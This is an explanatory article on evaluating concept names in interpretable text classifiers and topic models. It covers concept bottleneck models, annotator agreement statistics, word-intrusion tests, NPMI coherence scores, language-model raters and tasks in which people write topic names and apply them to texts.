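# Measuring whether natural-language concept names are clear, specific and valid

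## What a concept name does and how it can fail

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories or rates them, for example by predicting a reviewer's star rating from the words of a restaurant review. The most accurate classifiers use millions of numerical parameters that no person can read. To make the computation easier to inspect, researchers have built classifiers and analysis tools that present it as a list of named properties, such as "menu variety" or "legal threats". A concept is a property of a text that such a system scores, and a concept name is the short phrase that identifies that property to readers.

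A list of concept names helps only if the names are understandable and true. Researchers have tested this on human readers since at least 2009, when they ran word tests on topic models, which are programs that group words that often occur together. Such tests are slow, and a large system may hold thousands of names, so later researchers have often looked for automatic measures that could replace the readers. Whether a measure can do so depends on which human judgment it is supposed to match.

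### A classifier that rates restaurants

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, describe the Text Bottleneck Model, a classifier they trained on restaurant reviews among other texts. One of its concepts is "Menu Variety". GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, reads each review and picks one of four answers to a question about how the review describes the menu's variety and originality. A fixed table converts "wide variety" to +1, "low variety" to −1, and "uncertain" or "not applicable" to 0. The classifier then multiplies each concept's score by a weight fitted to the training reviews and adds up the results.

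A review might score +1 on "Customer Recommendation" and "Menu Variety" and −1 on "Atmosphere" and "Value for Money". With invented weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a starting value of 3.0, the sum is 3.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 3.1, and the classifier predicts three stars. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because the text affects the prediction only through the concept scores. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) attributes the design's appeal to people being able to inspect the concepts and intervene on them. For example, a manager who thinks the atmosphere score is wrong can change it from −1 to +1, which raises the sum to 3.9 and the prediction to four stars.

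GPT-4 also writes the list of concepts, proposing new ones to separate reviews that get the same scores on the current list. For example, if the list holds only "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality", a three-star review that praises both but complains of limited choices gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. Adding "Menu Variety" separates them. Generating the names saves a lot of labour, because useful concepts in text depend on the task and context and, as *Gated Concept Adapters* notes, are hard to list in advance. But it also means that nobody has vetted the names.

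In this classifier the name comes before the scores. Many interpretability tools instead start from a feature, a unit that already exists inside a trained model, and then look for a name. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work. Usually, a researcher collects the passages to which a unit responds most strongly, and a second language model sums up what they share in a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". A feature fires on a text when its value there exceeds some threshold, which the survey sets at zero for a neuron, a single computing unit of the network. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an intermediate design, in which a classifier's individual neurons learn to represent specific concepts without GPT-4 having to label the texts.

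All of these systems compute their predictions from the scores, not the names. If someone relabelled the column of "Menu Variety" scores as "Parking", the classifier would predict the same stars, but its explanation would be false. Accuracy on test data therefore does not show whether a name is wrong. Being able to intervene does not help much either, because a manager who corrects "Atmosphere" has corrected the wrong thing if that column actually tracks complaints about noise.

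### Four questions about a name

A concept name is clear if a person can say what it means without seeing any of the texts. Its specificity is how narrowly it picks out texts. "Mentions food" is clear, but in a collection of restaurant reviews it has almost no specificity because it is true of nearly every review. "86'd dishes", kitchen slang for dishes that have run out, is specific enough, but most diners wouldn't know what it means.

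A name can be clear and specific and still be wrong. Suppose someone names a feature "mentions a birthday" because the reviews they inspected happened to describe birthday dinners, but the feature fires on any mention of a large party. The name is then invalid, because a valid name is true of the texts on which the concept fires and false of the others. Two people marking which reviews mention a birthday would still agree almost perfectly, but their agreement shows that the name is easy to apply, not that it fits the feature.

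Annotators can also disagree about a concept name that appears valid. Three annotators might often split over whether a reviewer describes "generous portions", while their majority vote matches the concept's scores on most reviews. Validity presupposes a settled answer to whether the name is true of a text, but here three different annotators might have reached a different majority.

Published work sometimes conflates these questions. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, define "conceptual clarity" as the agreement between independent annotators who are given only a concept's definition. This test is stricter than asking readers whether a phrase makes sense to them, and it follows the long-standing practice in social science of writing a codebook and checking that separate coders reach the same answers. But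 it measures whether people apply a name consistently, which is different from whether they find it readable, since people may find a name readable and apply it in different ways without noticing. Feldhus and Kopf note that a description can also be accurate but incomprehensible, and that researchers who study the internals of language models use human evaluation less than neighbouring fields do.

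A concept name is also valid only for a particular collection of texts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image classifier in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They named the same 123 neurons twice, using two sets of labelled pictures, and 60 of the neurons received very different names. One neuron was named "pool-table" with one set and "horse" with the other, although the network had not changed. They acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to several things, but they found that the rival name usually scored too low to count. So a name checked on restaurant reviews needs to be checked again on hotel reviews.

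### The usual defects

"Quality of content" is a vague name. It could refer to the food, the menu or the writing in the review, and it doesn't specify what counts as high quality. Short, ordinary names can also be vague. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) has a concept called "Food" whose value can be positive, negative or unknown, so a reader has to know that a positive value means the review praises the food, not that it mentions food.

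"Friendly and fast service" is a compound name that joins two ideas, and service can fit one without the other. If a waiter was charming but took an hour, one annotator might say yes and another no, and the concept's weight in the formula may reflect either friendliness or speed. "Menu Variety" has a milder form of this problem, because the question behind it asks about variety and originality together, and a menu can be long but unoriginal. Joining two ideas does less harm when the wording fixes how they combine. Wang and colleagues give the example "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative", which makes it fairly clear that the first part must be present and the second absent.

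A label-restating name repeats what the classifier is meant to predict. "Overall positive review" is clear and people would largely agree on it, but it doesn't explain a high star rating. Such names are tempting because they predict the label well. When Ludan and colleagues trained their restaurant classifier five times, the two most accurate versions were the ones with concepts such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". Wang and colleagues found a similar concept, "mention of athlete or sports team", in a classifier that separates sports news from other news. Its correlation with the label was 0.94. On its own it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.972, against 0.980 for the full two-concept bottleneck, so the other concept added almost nothing.

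Redundancy is a defect of the list as a whole, since each name might pass inspection alone. A run of the same method on fake news had already accepted "Misleading Information" and "Misleading Language", along with "Non-credible Sources" and "unverified sources", when GPT-4 proposed "Misleading Information in the Title". Overlapping names like these split one idea's weight among several entries. They also make the list longer, which can make the concepts harder to recognise. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 56.8% when it used 32.

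Some names are impossible to judge from the text. The fake-news classifier had a concept called "Fact Checking", and GPT-4 would describe an article as fact-checkable even though the model had no outside source to consult. The phrase is easy to understand, but the article doesn't contain the information needed to apply it. Names can also be too narrow to be useful. When Ludan and colleagues cut the restaurant training set to 50 reviews, the classifier produced the concept "Menu Misrepresentation", which they took as a sign of overfitting to the small sample. Programs can catch some of these defects by comparing names with the label and with one another.

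### Counting overlap and agreement

Precision and recall measure a name's validity. Suppose the feature named "mentions a birthday" fires on 40 of 1,000 reviews, people judge the name true of 50, and 30 reviews are in both groups. If the name is treated as a prediction of where the feature fires, precision is the share of its predictions that are right, 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the firings that it predicts, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Feldhus and Kopf call roughly the same two measures purity and coverage. A name that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. Some studies instead treat people's answers as the truth and the feature as the prediction, which swaps the two values.

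The true-negative rate is the share of reviews without the concept that the name correctly leaves out. Here it is 940 out of 960, or 0.98, even though the name is wrong for two in five of the reviews it is applied to. Statistics textbooks call this rate specificity, but it doesn't measure how narrow a name is. Rare concepts always produce many easy negatives, which inflate this rate and also distort measures of agreement between people.

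Let two annotators each read 100 reviews and mark the ones that mention a birthday. Each marks 10, and they have 5 in common.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 5 + 85 = 90 reviews, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 reviews at random would agree nearly as often. Both would mark a given review with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement on chance that the annotators achieve:

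κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. If each annotator had marked 50 reviews and raw agreement had still been 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure for a rare concept, because most of it comes from texts that nobody would have marked.

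Kappa is unstable when a concept is rare. If each annotator marks 2 reviews out of 100, kappa is 1 when they pick the same two, 0.49 when they share one and slightly below zero when they share none, so the assessment of the name depends on a couple of texts. Wang and colleagues had people apply each definition to 25 texts, where a concept true of one text in ten would come up two or three times. Researchers can add more positive examples, but that changes the agreement expected by chance and makes kappas from differently chosen samples hard to compare. Landis and Koch proposed the customary bands for interpreting kappa in 1977, including "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but offered no evidence for the cut-offs.

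Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle any number of annotators, missing answers and ordered scales such as one to five stars. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance from all annotators' pooled answers, while kappa uses each annotator's own rate. In the birthday example, alpha is 0.45, which is nearly the same as kappa.

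Agreement on how to apply real concept names can be low. Wang and colleagues trained Text Bottleneck Models with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the original GPT-4, and asked people to apply the resulting concepts. Average kappa between two people was 0.27 on a sarcasm dataset and 0.45 on science and technology news. Average kappa between the model's labels and the people's majority label was 0.26 and 0.43 on the same datasets. A person who reads one of the classifier's explanations and applies the concept name to a disputed text will often get a different answer from the one the classifier used.

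### What it means to track human judgment

Researchers often report that an automatic measure "tracks" or "aligns with" human judgment, which can mean several things. The measure may rank names in the same order as people do. It may accept and reject the same names. Or it may only give the same average over a whole set. The invented ratings below, on a scale of 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 3, show how far these kinds of agreement can diverge.

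| Name | People | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions parking" | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| "slow service" | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| "atmosphere" | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| "quality of content" | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Same verdict as people | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Rank correlation compares the order of scores and ignores their size. The table uses Spearman's version, which replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Kendall's version is based on the number of pairs of names that both orderings put in the same order. It is usually lower on the same data, and for Measure B it is 0.33.

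Measure A would work for choosing the best of several candidate names, but as a filter it would accept every name. Measure B would make a good filter. Measure C's average matches the human average exactly, but the measure is wrong about every name. Agreement between a measure's verdicts and people's needs the same correction for chance as agreement between annotators. If people accept 90 names out of 100, a measure that accepts all 100 matches their verdicts 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

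Wang and colleagues found that language models can agree more than people do on how to apply a concept. Their method keeps a concept only if two models from different companies apply it with a kappa of at least 0.70. For five of the resulting concepts on science and technology news, all of which required reading comprehension and not just pattern matching, kappa averaged 0.75 between the models and 0.39 between people. The models agreed more than people did on four of the five. Some of that gap is expected, since the method selected these concepts for high agreement between models. On nine Text Bottleneck concepts from the same news data, which had not been screened this way, the averages were close, at about 0.42 for models and 0.45 for people. Similar averages do not establish that models and people agreed on the same concepts, and five concepts are too few to tell whether ranking them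 by the models' agreement would give the same order as ranking them by people's.

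## Word-intrusion tests and coherence scores in topic models

Given a collection of texts and a chosen number of topics, a topic model finds which words tend to occur in the same texts. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, but researchers usually show readers only the five or ten most probable words. For a topic in restaurant reviews, these might be "waiter", "slow", "rude", "minutes" and "table". The model also represents each text as a mixture of topics, for example 70% service and 30% desserts.

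The model doesn't name its topics. Somebody has to read "waiter, slow, rude, minutes, table" and come up with "slow service" or "bad service". If the top words have nothing in common, no name will fit, so researchers began by checking the word lists.

### The two intruder tests

Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to texts it was not trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) objected that this measures prediction and does not evaluate the topics themselves, and they designed two tests in which people judge the topics.

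In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. Most people pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". No word stands out in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", so people guess. The topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the true intruder, and guessing produces a score of about one in six.

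A low score can come from a single word that doesn't fit the topic. One topic from newspaper articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

The topic-intrusion test checks whether topics fit texts. A person reads an article's title and first few sentences and then sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the most weight in the article, according to the model, and the fourth is a random topic with little weight. The person has to find the fourth. The score, topic log odds, penalises a wrong answer by how much weight the wrongly rejected topic had. For each person it is

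log (weight of the true intruder / weight of the topic the person chose)

and the article's score is the average over people. A correct answer gives 0. If the intruder has a weight of 0.001 and someone rejects a topic with a weight of 0.1, that answer gives ln(0.001 / 0.1) = −4.6. If two of eight people make this mistake and the others are right, the article's score is about −1.15. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, had a high score. The article "Book" had a low one, because it touches on history, science and commerce and no few topics sum it up.

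Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each. Eight paid online workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the highest held-out likelihood, but its topics scored worst on both human tests. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler model that became the standard, did best on word intrusion in most cases. Across the models, those with a better statistical fit tended to have lower model precision.

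The differences in fit were small. With 100 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated model gave held-out words a probability about 2.5% higher than LDA did. Chang and colleagues also note a possible confound. When topics are closely related, the intruder may come from a neighbouring topic and be hard to spot even if the list makes sense. Still, the result showed that researchers couldn't assume a model with better predictions also had more readable topics.

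### Replacing readers with word counts

Intruder tests need new participants for every new model. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (2010), Newman, Lau and Grieser looked for a program that could judge topics instead. They had people rate the coherence of each topic's top ten words on a three-point scale, and tried to predict the ratings using WordNet (a database of word meanings), Google searches and Wikipedia. A simple count of how often a topic's words occur near each other in Wikipedia correlated with the ratings about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. The WordNet measures gave inconsistent results.

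This kind of coherence score relies on the fact that words about the same subject tend to appear in the same passages. The version that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, compared with three other automatic scores. For two words, NPMI is

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ p(w₁, w₂) / ( p(w₁) × p(w₂) ) ] / ( −log p(w₁, w₂) )

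Here p(w₁) is the share of short passages, typically ten words long, that contain the first word, and p(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both words. A program computes these shares from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia.

Suppose "menu" occurs in 1% of passages, "dessert" in 2%, and both together in 0.2%. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.02% of passages (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002), so they occur together ten times as often as expected by chance. The pair's NPMI is ln(10) / −ln(0.002) = 2.303 / 6.215, or about 0.37. NPMI is 1 for two words that only ever occur together, 0 for unrelated words and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

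The division in the formula corrects a bias towards rare words. Without it, two words that always occur together score 4.6 if they appear in 1% of passages and 9.2 if they appear in 0.01%. Lau and colleagues found the same bias in real topics. People gave the top rating to both "electron, laser, magnetic, voltage, wavelength" and "college, education, school, student, university". On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncorrected score was 0.54 for the electron topic and 0.38 for the college topic, whose words are much more common. With NPMI, the electron topic scored 0.52 and the college topic 0.57.

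Lau and colleagues tested whether the scores could replace human raters. They took the topics from the 2009 study, about 900 per collection, and gathered an average of 8.4 new ratings per topic. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. The reference texts came from the same source as the topics.

| | Wikipedia topics | News topics |
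|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, averaged by model | 0.903 | 0.979 |
| NPMI and ratings, single topics | 0.638 | 0.741 |
| One rater and the other raters, single topics | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| Intrusion and ratings, averaged by model | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| Intrusion and ratings, single topics | 0.665 | 0.641 |

The correlations above 0.9 did much to justify using NPMI, but each was calculated from only nine models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.98. Averaging over 50 or more topics also cancels out errors on individual topics. The single-topic correlations, which are lower, are more relevant to judging whether a particular topic is readable.

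Even so, NPMI predicted a topic's average rating at least as well as one rater did. That is a fairly weak standard, since one person's rating on a three-point scale is noisy. Lau and colleagues also built a program that uses word counts to pick out the intruder. For single topics, its correlation with human model precision was between 0.55 and 0.65, while two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.735 for Wikipedia and 0.770 for news.

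The bottom row of the table shows that the two human tests measure somewhat different things. With the intruder removed, people rated "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder" as highly coherent, since one odd word doesn't make a list incoherent. In the intrusion test, many chose "loch", one of the topic's own words, which lowered the score to 0.25. The reverse happened with "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist". The topic's own words had a coherence of only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the intruder was so different from them that the intrusion score was 1.00. A high intrusion score may therefore reflect an easy intruder rather than a good topic.

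### The challenge to coherence scores

Developers later built topic models from neural networks and reported much higher NPMI. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on such models and found that all claimed better coherence but none had systematically checked this with people. The evidence for NPMI came from older models and might not apply to neural ones, because their internal word representations are mathematically close to co-occurrence counts. A neural model could therefore score well on NPMI without giving readers a better account of the texts.

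Hoyle and colleagues tested LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tuned each model for the highest NPMI and took 50 topics per model from each collection, 300 in all. At least fifteen people judged each topic on each task, because a power calculation had shown that the eight used in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

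Dirichlet-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI. People did better on its topics in the intrusion test, but they gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Average ratings ranged only from 2.5 to 2.8 on the three-point scale, and average intrusion scores only from 0.7 to 0.8. Over all 300 topics, with Wikipedia as the reference, NPMI had a rank correlation of 0.44 with ratings and 0.40 with intrusion scores.

That is well below the 0.64 to 0.74 reported in 2014. The change from Pearson to rank correlation doesn't explain the drop, since Lau and colleagues noted that rank correlation tends to give higher values on this task. Tuning may explain some of it, because it probably removed many bad topics, and correlations are lower when most items are similar in quality. But developers use NPMI to choose between well-tuned models like these.

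Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often the scores would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the same collection, treated them as the output of two models, and compared the automatic scores with people's answers. Depending on the texts and the human task, between 31% and 48% of the statistically significant differences in NPMI did not correspond to a meaningful difference in people's answers. For C_v, another score based on co-occurrence, the lowest rate across texts and tasks was 19%.

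The topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most suggest why. These four come from the *New York Times*.

| Top words | NPMI | Rating (1–3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
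| city, mayor, state, county, governor and four more | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the top row often appear together in financial reports, but few people recognise them. The bedroom topic corresponds to property listings, which the newspaper does publish, but someone who sees only the words may not make the connection. The bottom two lists are easy to understand. Their low NPMI may be due to related words such as "medicaid" and "welfare" not often appearing within the same ten words.

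Unfamiliar vocabulary accounts for part of the disagreement, because co-occurrence scores don't take into account which words a reader knows. People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. A topic about fungi, with words such as "basidia" and "hyphae", had an average rating of 2.6 from people who knew the terms and 2.1 from those who didn't. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, the correlation with ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Even then, the best automatic score gave false alarms about one time in six.

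*LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025) still uses NPMI to evaluate topics from three collections of tweets, on the grounds that it correlates with human judgment better than other coherence measures. That correlation may not hold for tweets. *TopiCLEAR* (2025) cites a study by Doogan and Buntine that found no correlation between coherence scores and human interpretability on tweets, and notes that short texts contain few word co-occurrences to count. It also cites evidence that tuning a score's settings can substantially improve its agreement with human judgment, so the choice of settings may matter as much as the choice of score.

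### Language models as raters

A language model can respond to what words mean even if they rarely appear together. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same 300 topics, with instructions adapted from those for the human participants. ChatGPT's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best NPMI setting and 0.65 between people.

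In the intrusion test, ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics. ChatGPT's results had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's, slightly below the 0.40 for NPMI and far below the 0.64 between people.

These results are for 2023 models. FLAN-T5 XL, a smaller open model, scored only 0.25 on the rating task, and two other small models mostly failed. Stammbach and colleagues warned that better prompts or newer models might reverse their negative results. Other researchers adopted both tasks anyway. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, uses language-model ratings and intruder detection as a stand-in for human interpretability and reports that its topics do best on both. The 2023 comparison gives reasonable support for the ratings but much less for the intruder results.

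Ratings can also agree closely and still miss much of how readers interpret a topic. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) compared a GPT model's ratings of topics with people's interpretations of them. The model rated topics about students, freedom, women and Russia all "very related", although people interpreted them differently. The paper concludes that the ratings have limited validity as a measure of interpretation.

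*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still treats whether automatic scores match human judgment as an open question, particularly in specialised fields. It collected 1,650 answers to word-intrusion tasks from five annotators, covering 18 models built with six methods. The tasks controlled for word frequency so that annotators couldn't find the intruder by looking for an unusually rare or common word. It also collected 2,335 answers to a new task, topic word mixing, which tests whether people can tell if a list of words comes from one topic or mixes two. This targets a weakness of the older tests, in which a model's topics could each pass even if they were nearly identical.

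### Coherent lists and bad names

A topic can also have a coherent word list but poorly matched texts. Stammbach and colleagues trained 20 topic models, with between 20 and 400 topics, on each of two collections and measured how well the resulting groups of texts matched existing categories. On Wikipedia, with broad categories, ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists had a correlation of −0.38 with the quality of the grouping. When ChatGPT instead labelled each topic's main texts, the uniformity of those labels had a correlation of 0.72. On summaries of legislative bills, the paper's table gives correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 for the two methods, although its text reports no correlation for the word ratings.

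Topic intrusion deals with this problem by showing readers the text, and researchers still use variants of it. In *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), two annotators saw 50 passages, each with its three top topics and an intruder, and rated how relevant each topic was. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.66. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, proposes an automatic method that likewise assesses a model's topics together with its descriptions of texts.

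People in word-intrusion tests see a topic as a list of words, without a name. In the 2009 study, they had little trouble finding the intruder added to "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Someone could name that topic "art exhibitions", "culture" or "art theft". "Culture" is too broad, and "art theft" is presumably false of most of the articles. Model precision and NPMI would be the same for all three names, because neither calculation uses the name. To find out which name fits, researchers have to ask people to apply the names to texts.

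## Asking people to name a topic and apply the name to new texts

Social scientists had a procedure for testing names on texts long before topic models. In content analysis, a researcher who wants to know how often newspapers blame the government for floods writes a codebook that defines the category. Several coders then read the same articles separately and mark the ones that fit. If they mark different articles, the count depends on who read them. A category therefore counts as a measure only if independent coders can apply it from its definition. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes the usual routine. A second coder applies the scheme, and the researcher calculates the agreement, inspects the disagreements and revises the scheme. They repeat these steps until agreement is adequate.

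With a topic model, the researcher names a topic only after the model has assigned texts to it. Other readers may see a different category in the same topic, or the name may not fit many of the topic's texts.

### Choosing among names

Published research often gives readers little help in judging this. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between 2018 and early 2021. Nineteen printed lists of top words, and more than half reported no other check on what the topics meant.

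One topic from the researchers' own model of Facebook posts by US senators shows why a word list is not enough to name a topic. Its top ten words were "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". A natural name for this list is "healthcare", but after reading 50 of the posts, the researchers named the topic "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". The name matters because a finding that female legislators talk more about healthcare has different implications from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

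Word-intrusion tests can't distinguish between the two names, so Ying and colleagues designed two tasks that include both the name and the text. In each, an online worker reads a post and sees four topic names, which the study calls labels. In the optimal-label task, the worker tries to pick the name that best summarises the post, and the correct answer is the name of the post's most probable topic. In the label-intrusion task, three of the names belong to the post's three most probable topics, and the worker tries to pick the one that doesn't. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

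Testing whether the tasks can detect bad names required two sets of names of known quality. Members of the team wrote "careful" names after reading each topic's words and 50 representative posts. Research assistants wrote "cursory" names from the words alone. One topic was named "Equal Pay for Women" in the careful set and "Working Class" in the cursory set, and another was named "Student Loan/Debt" and "Economy", respectively. A separate coder saw both names for 20 topics, along with the posts, and preferred the careful name for 19.

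All the posts in the test were about domestic policy. The wrong options came either from other domestic topics or from international and military ones.

| Task | Wrong options | Careful names | Cursory names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that doesn't belong | domestic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the name that doesn't belong | international or military | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Pick the best name | all domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
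| Pick the best name | all international or military | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Workers did each batch of 500 tasks twice, and no pair of runs differed significantly. But the scores depend heavily on which wrong options are offered. When the wrong options were names such as "Terrorism", the cursory names did as well as the careful ones, because even "Economy" is enough to distinguish a post about student loans from one about terrorism. The gap of 21 percentage points appeared only when the wrong options were other domestic topics. A researcher could therefore report over 90% accuracy for vague names by choosing distant wrong options. That would be fair if the research only compared domestic with foreign policy. For finer distinctions, Ying and colleagues think even the careful names' 70% accuracy may be a cause for concern.

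Both tasks also have limits. The best of four names may still be false of the post. If the options are "Agriculture", "Wall Street/Financial Sector", "Drug Abuse" and "Student Loan/Debt", a worker might choose "Agriculture" for a post about rural broadband. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the name is misleading, the topic model misjudged the post, or two names overlap, as "Deficits/Debt/Budget" and "Government Shutdown/Congressional Budget" seem to. Ying and colleagues set no pass mark, because workers are less accurate on technical texts even when the names are good.

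Some later versions of the task leave out the text. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) asks workers which of four sets of words is unrelated to a given name. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) asks a language model to choose among four names for one set of words. These versions are quicker, but they test a name only against the word list, so "Healthcare" would probably pass for the senators' topic.

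### Writing a name and then using it

The workers in these tasks judged names that researchers had already written. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote the names themselves, so no expert had to name every topic first. Each participant worked on one topic, in three steps.

1. In the label step, the participant reads the topic's top 15 words and seven texts in which the topic has a high weight, and writes a name for the category they suggest. The program samples these texts from all those above a threshold instead of taking the top seven, because the very top texts can suggest too narrow a name, such as "banning AR-15s" for a topic about gun control.
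2. In the fit step, the participant reads seven new texts one at a time and rates how well each fits the category, from 1 to 5. The topic's weight in these texts ranges from high to almost zero.
3. In the rank step, the participant puts the same seven texts in order of how well they represent the category. An Amazon review of kitchen sponges is mixed in to expose people who aren't paying attention.

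Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two newer methods on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress. The newer methods were CTM, a neural topic model, and BERTopic, which groups texts with similar numerical representations. For each method and collection, they tested eight of the 50 topics, 48 in total. They recruited at least four people per topic, and at least three remained after attention checks. The table shows average agreement between people, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

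| | Fit step | Rank step |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Six groups built from Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The bottom row is a check on the task. People agreed well when the texts actually shared a category, so the instructions probably didn't cause the low values elsewhere. But this check used only Wikipedia, and bills are harder for non-experts to read. Alpha also varied a lot between topics, with standard deviations of up to 0.30, and Hoyle and colleagues advise against using it to choose between topic models.

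The topics with the lowest agreement tended to be broad or to mix several themes. One BERTopic topic, with the top words "student", "school", "students", "education" and "schools", had an alpha of −0.16, which is below chance. It would probably have done well in a word-intrusion test, because these words clearly belong together. One person had named it "K-12 federal education legislation" and another "Educational reform and students' welfare". One of the new texts was a bill about community colleges, which fits the second name but not the first, because K-12 is American shorthand for schooling before college. For a topic about federal funds, with an alpha of −0.15, two of the names were "Bills" and "Legislative Acts", which fit every text in the collection.

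### Comparing people's ratings with the topic model

Agreement between people shows that a topic suggests a similar category to different readers. To check whether the topic model assigns texts to that category, Hoyle and colleagues calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each person's ratings and the topic's weights in the seven texts. In the example table, for a CTM topic about baseball, the last column gives the ratings of GPT-4o mini, which the study's tables shorten to GPT-4o.

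| Wikipedia article | Topic's weight | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Lieber, baseball pitcher | 0.74 | 5.00 | 3.97 |
| Johnny Evers, baseball player and manager | 0.61 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| Bobo Holloman, baseball pitcher | 0.49 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Barry Bonds, baseball player | 0.37 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Anthony Davis, basketball player | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1879 Navy football team | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
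| Edge, wrestler | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People never rated a text with a lower weight above one with a higher weight, but the correlation is 0.82 rather than 1 because they gave several texts the same rating. Kendall correlations on seven texts can therefore look modest even when the match is about as good as possible.

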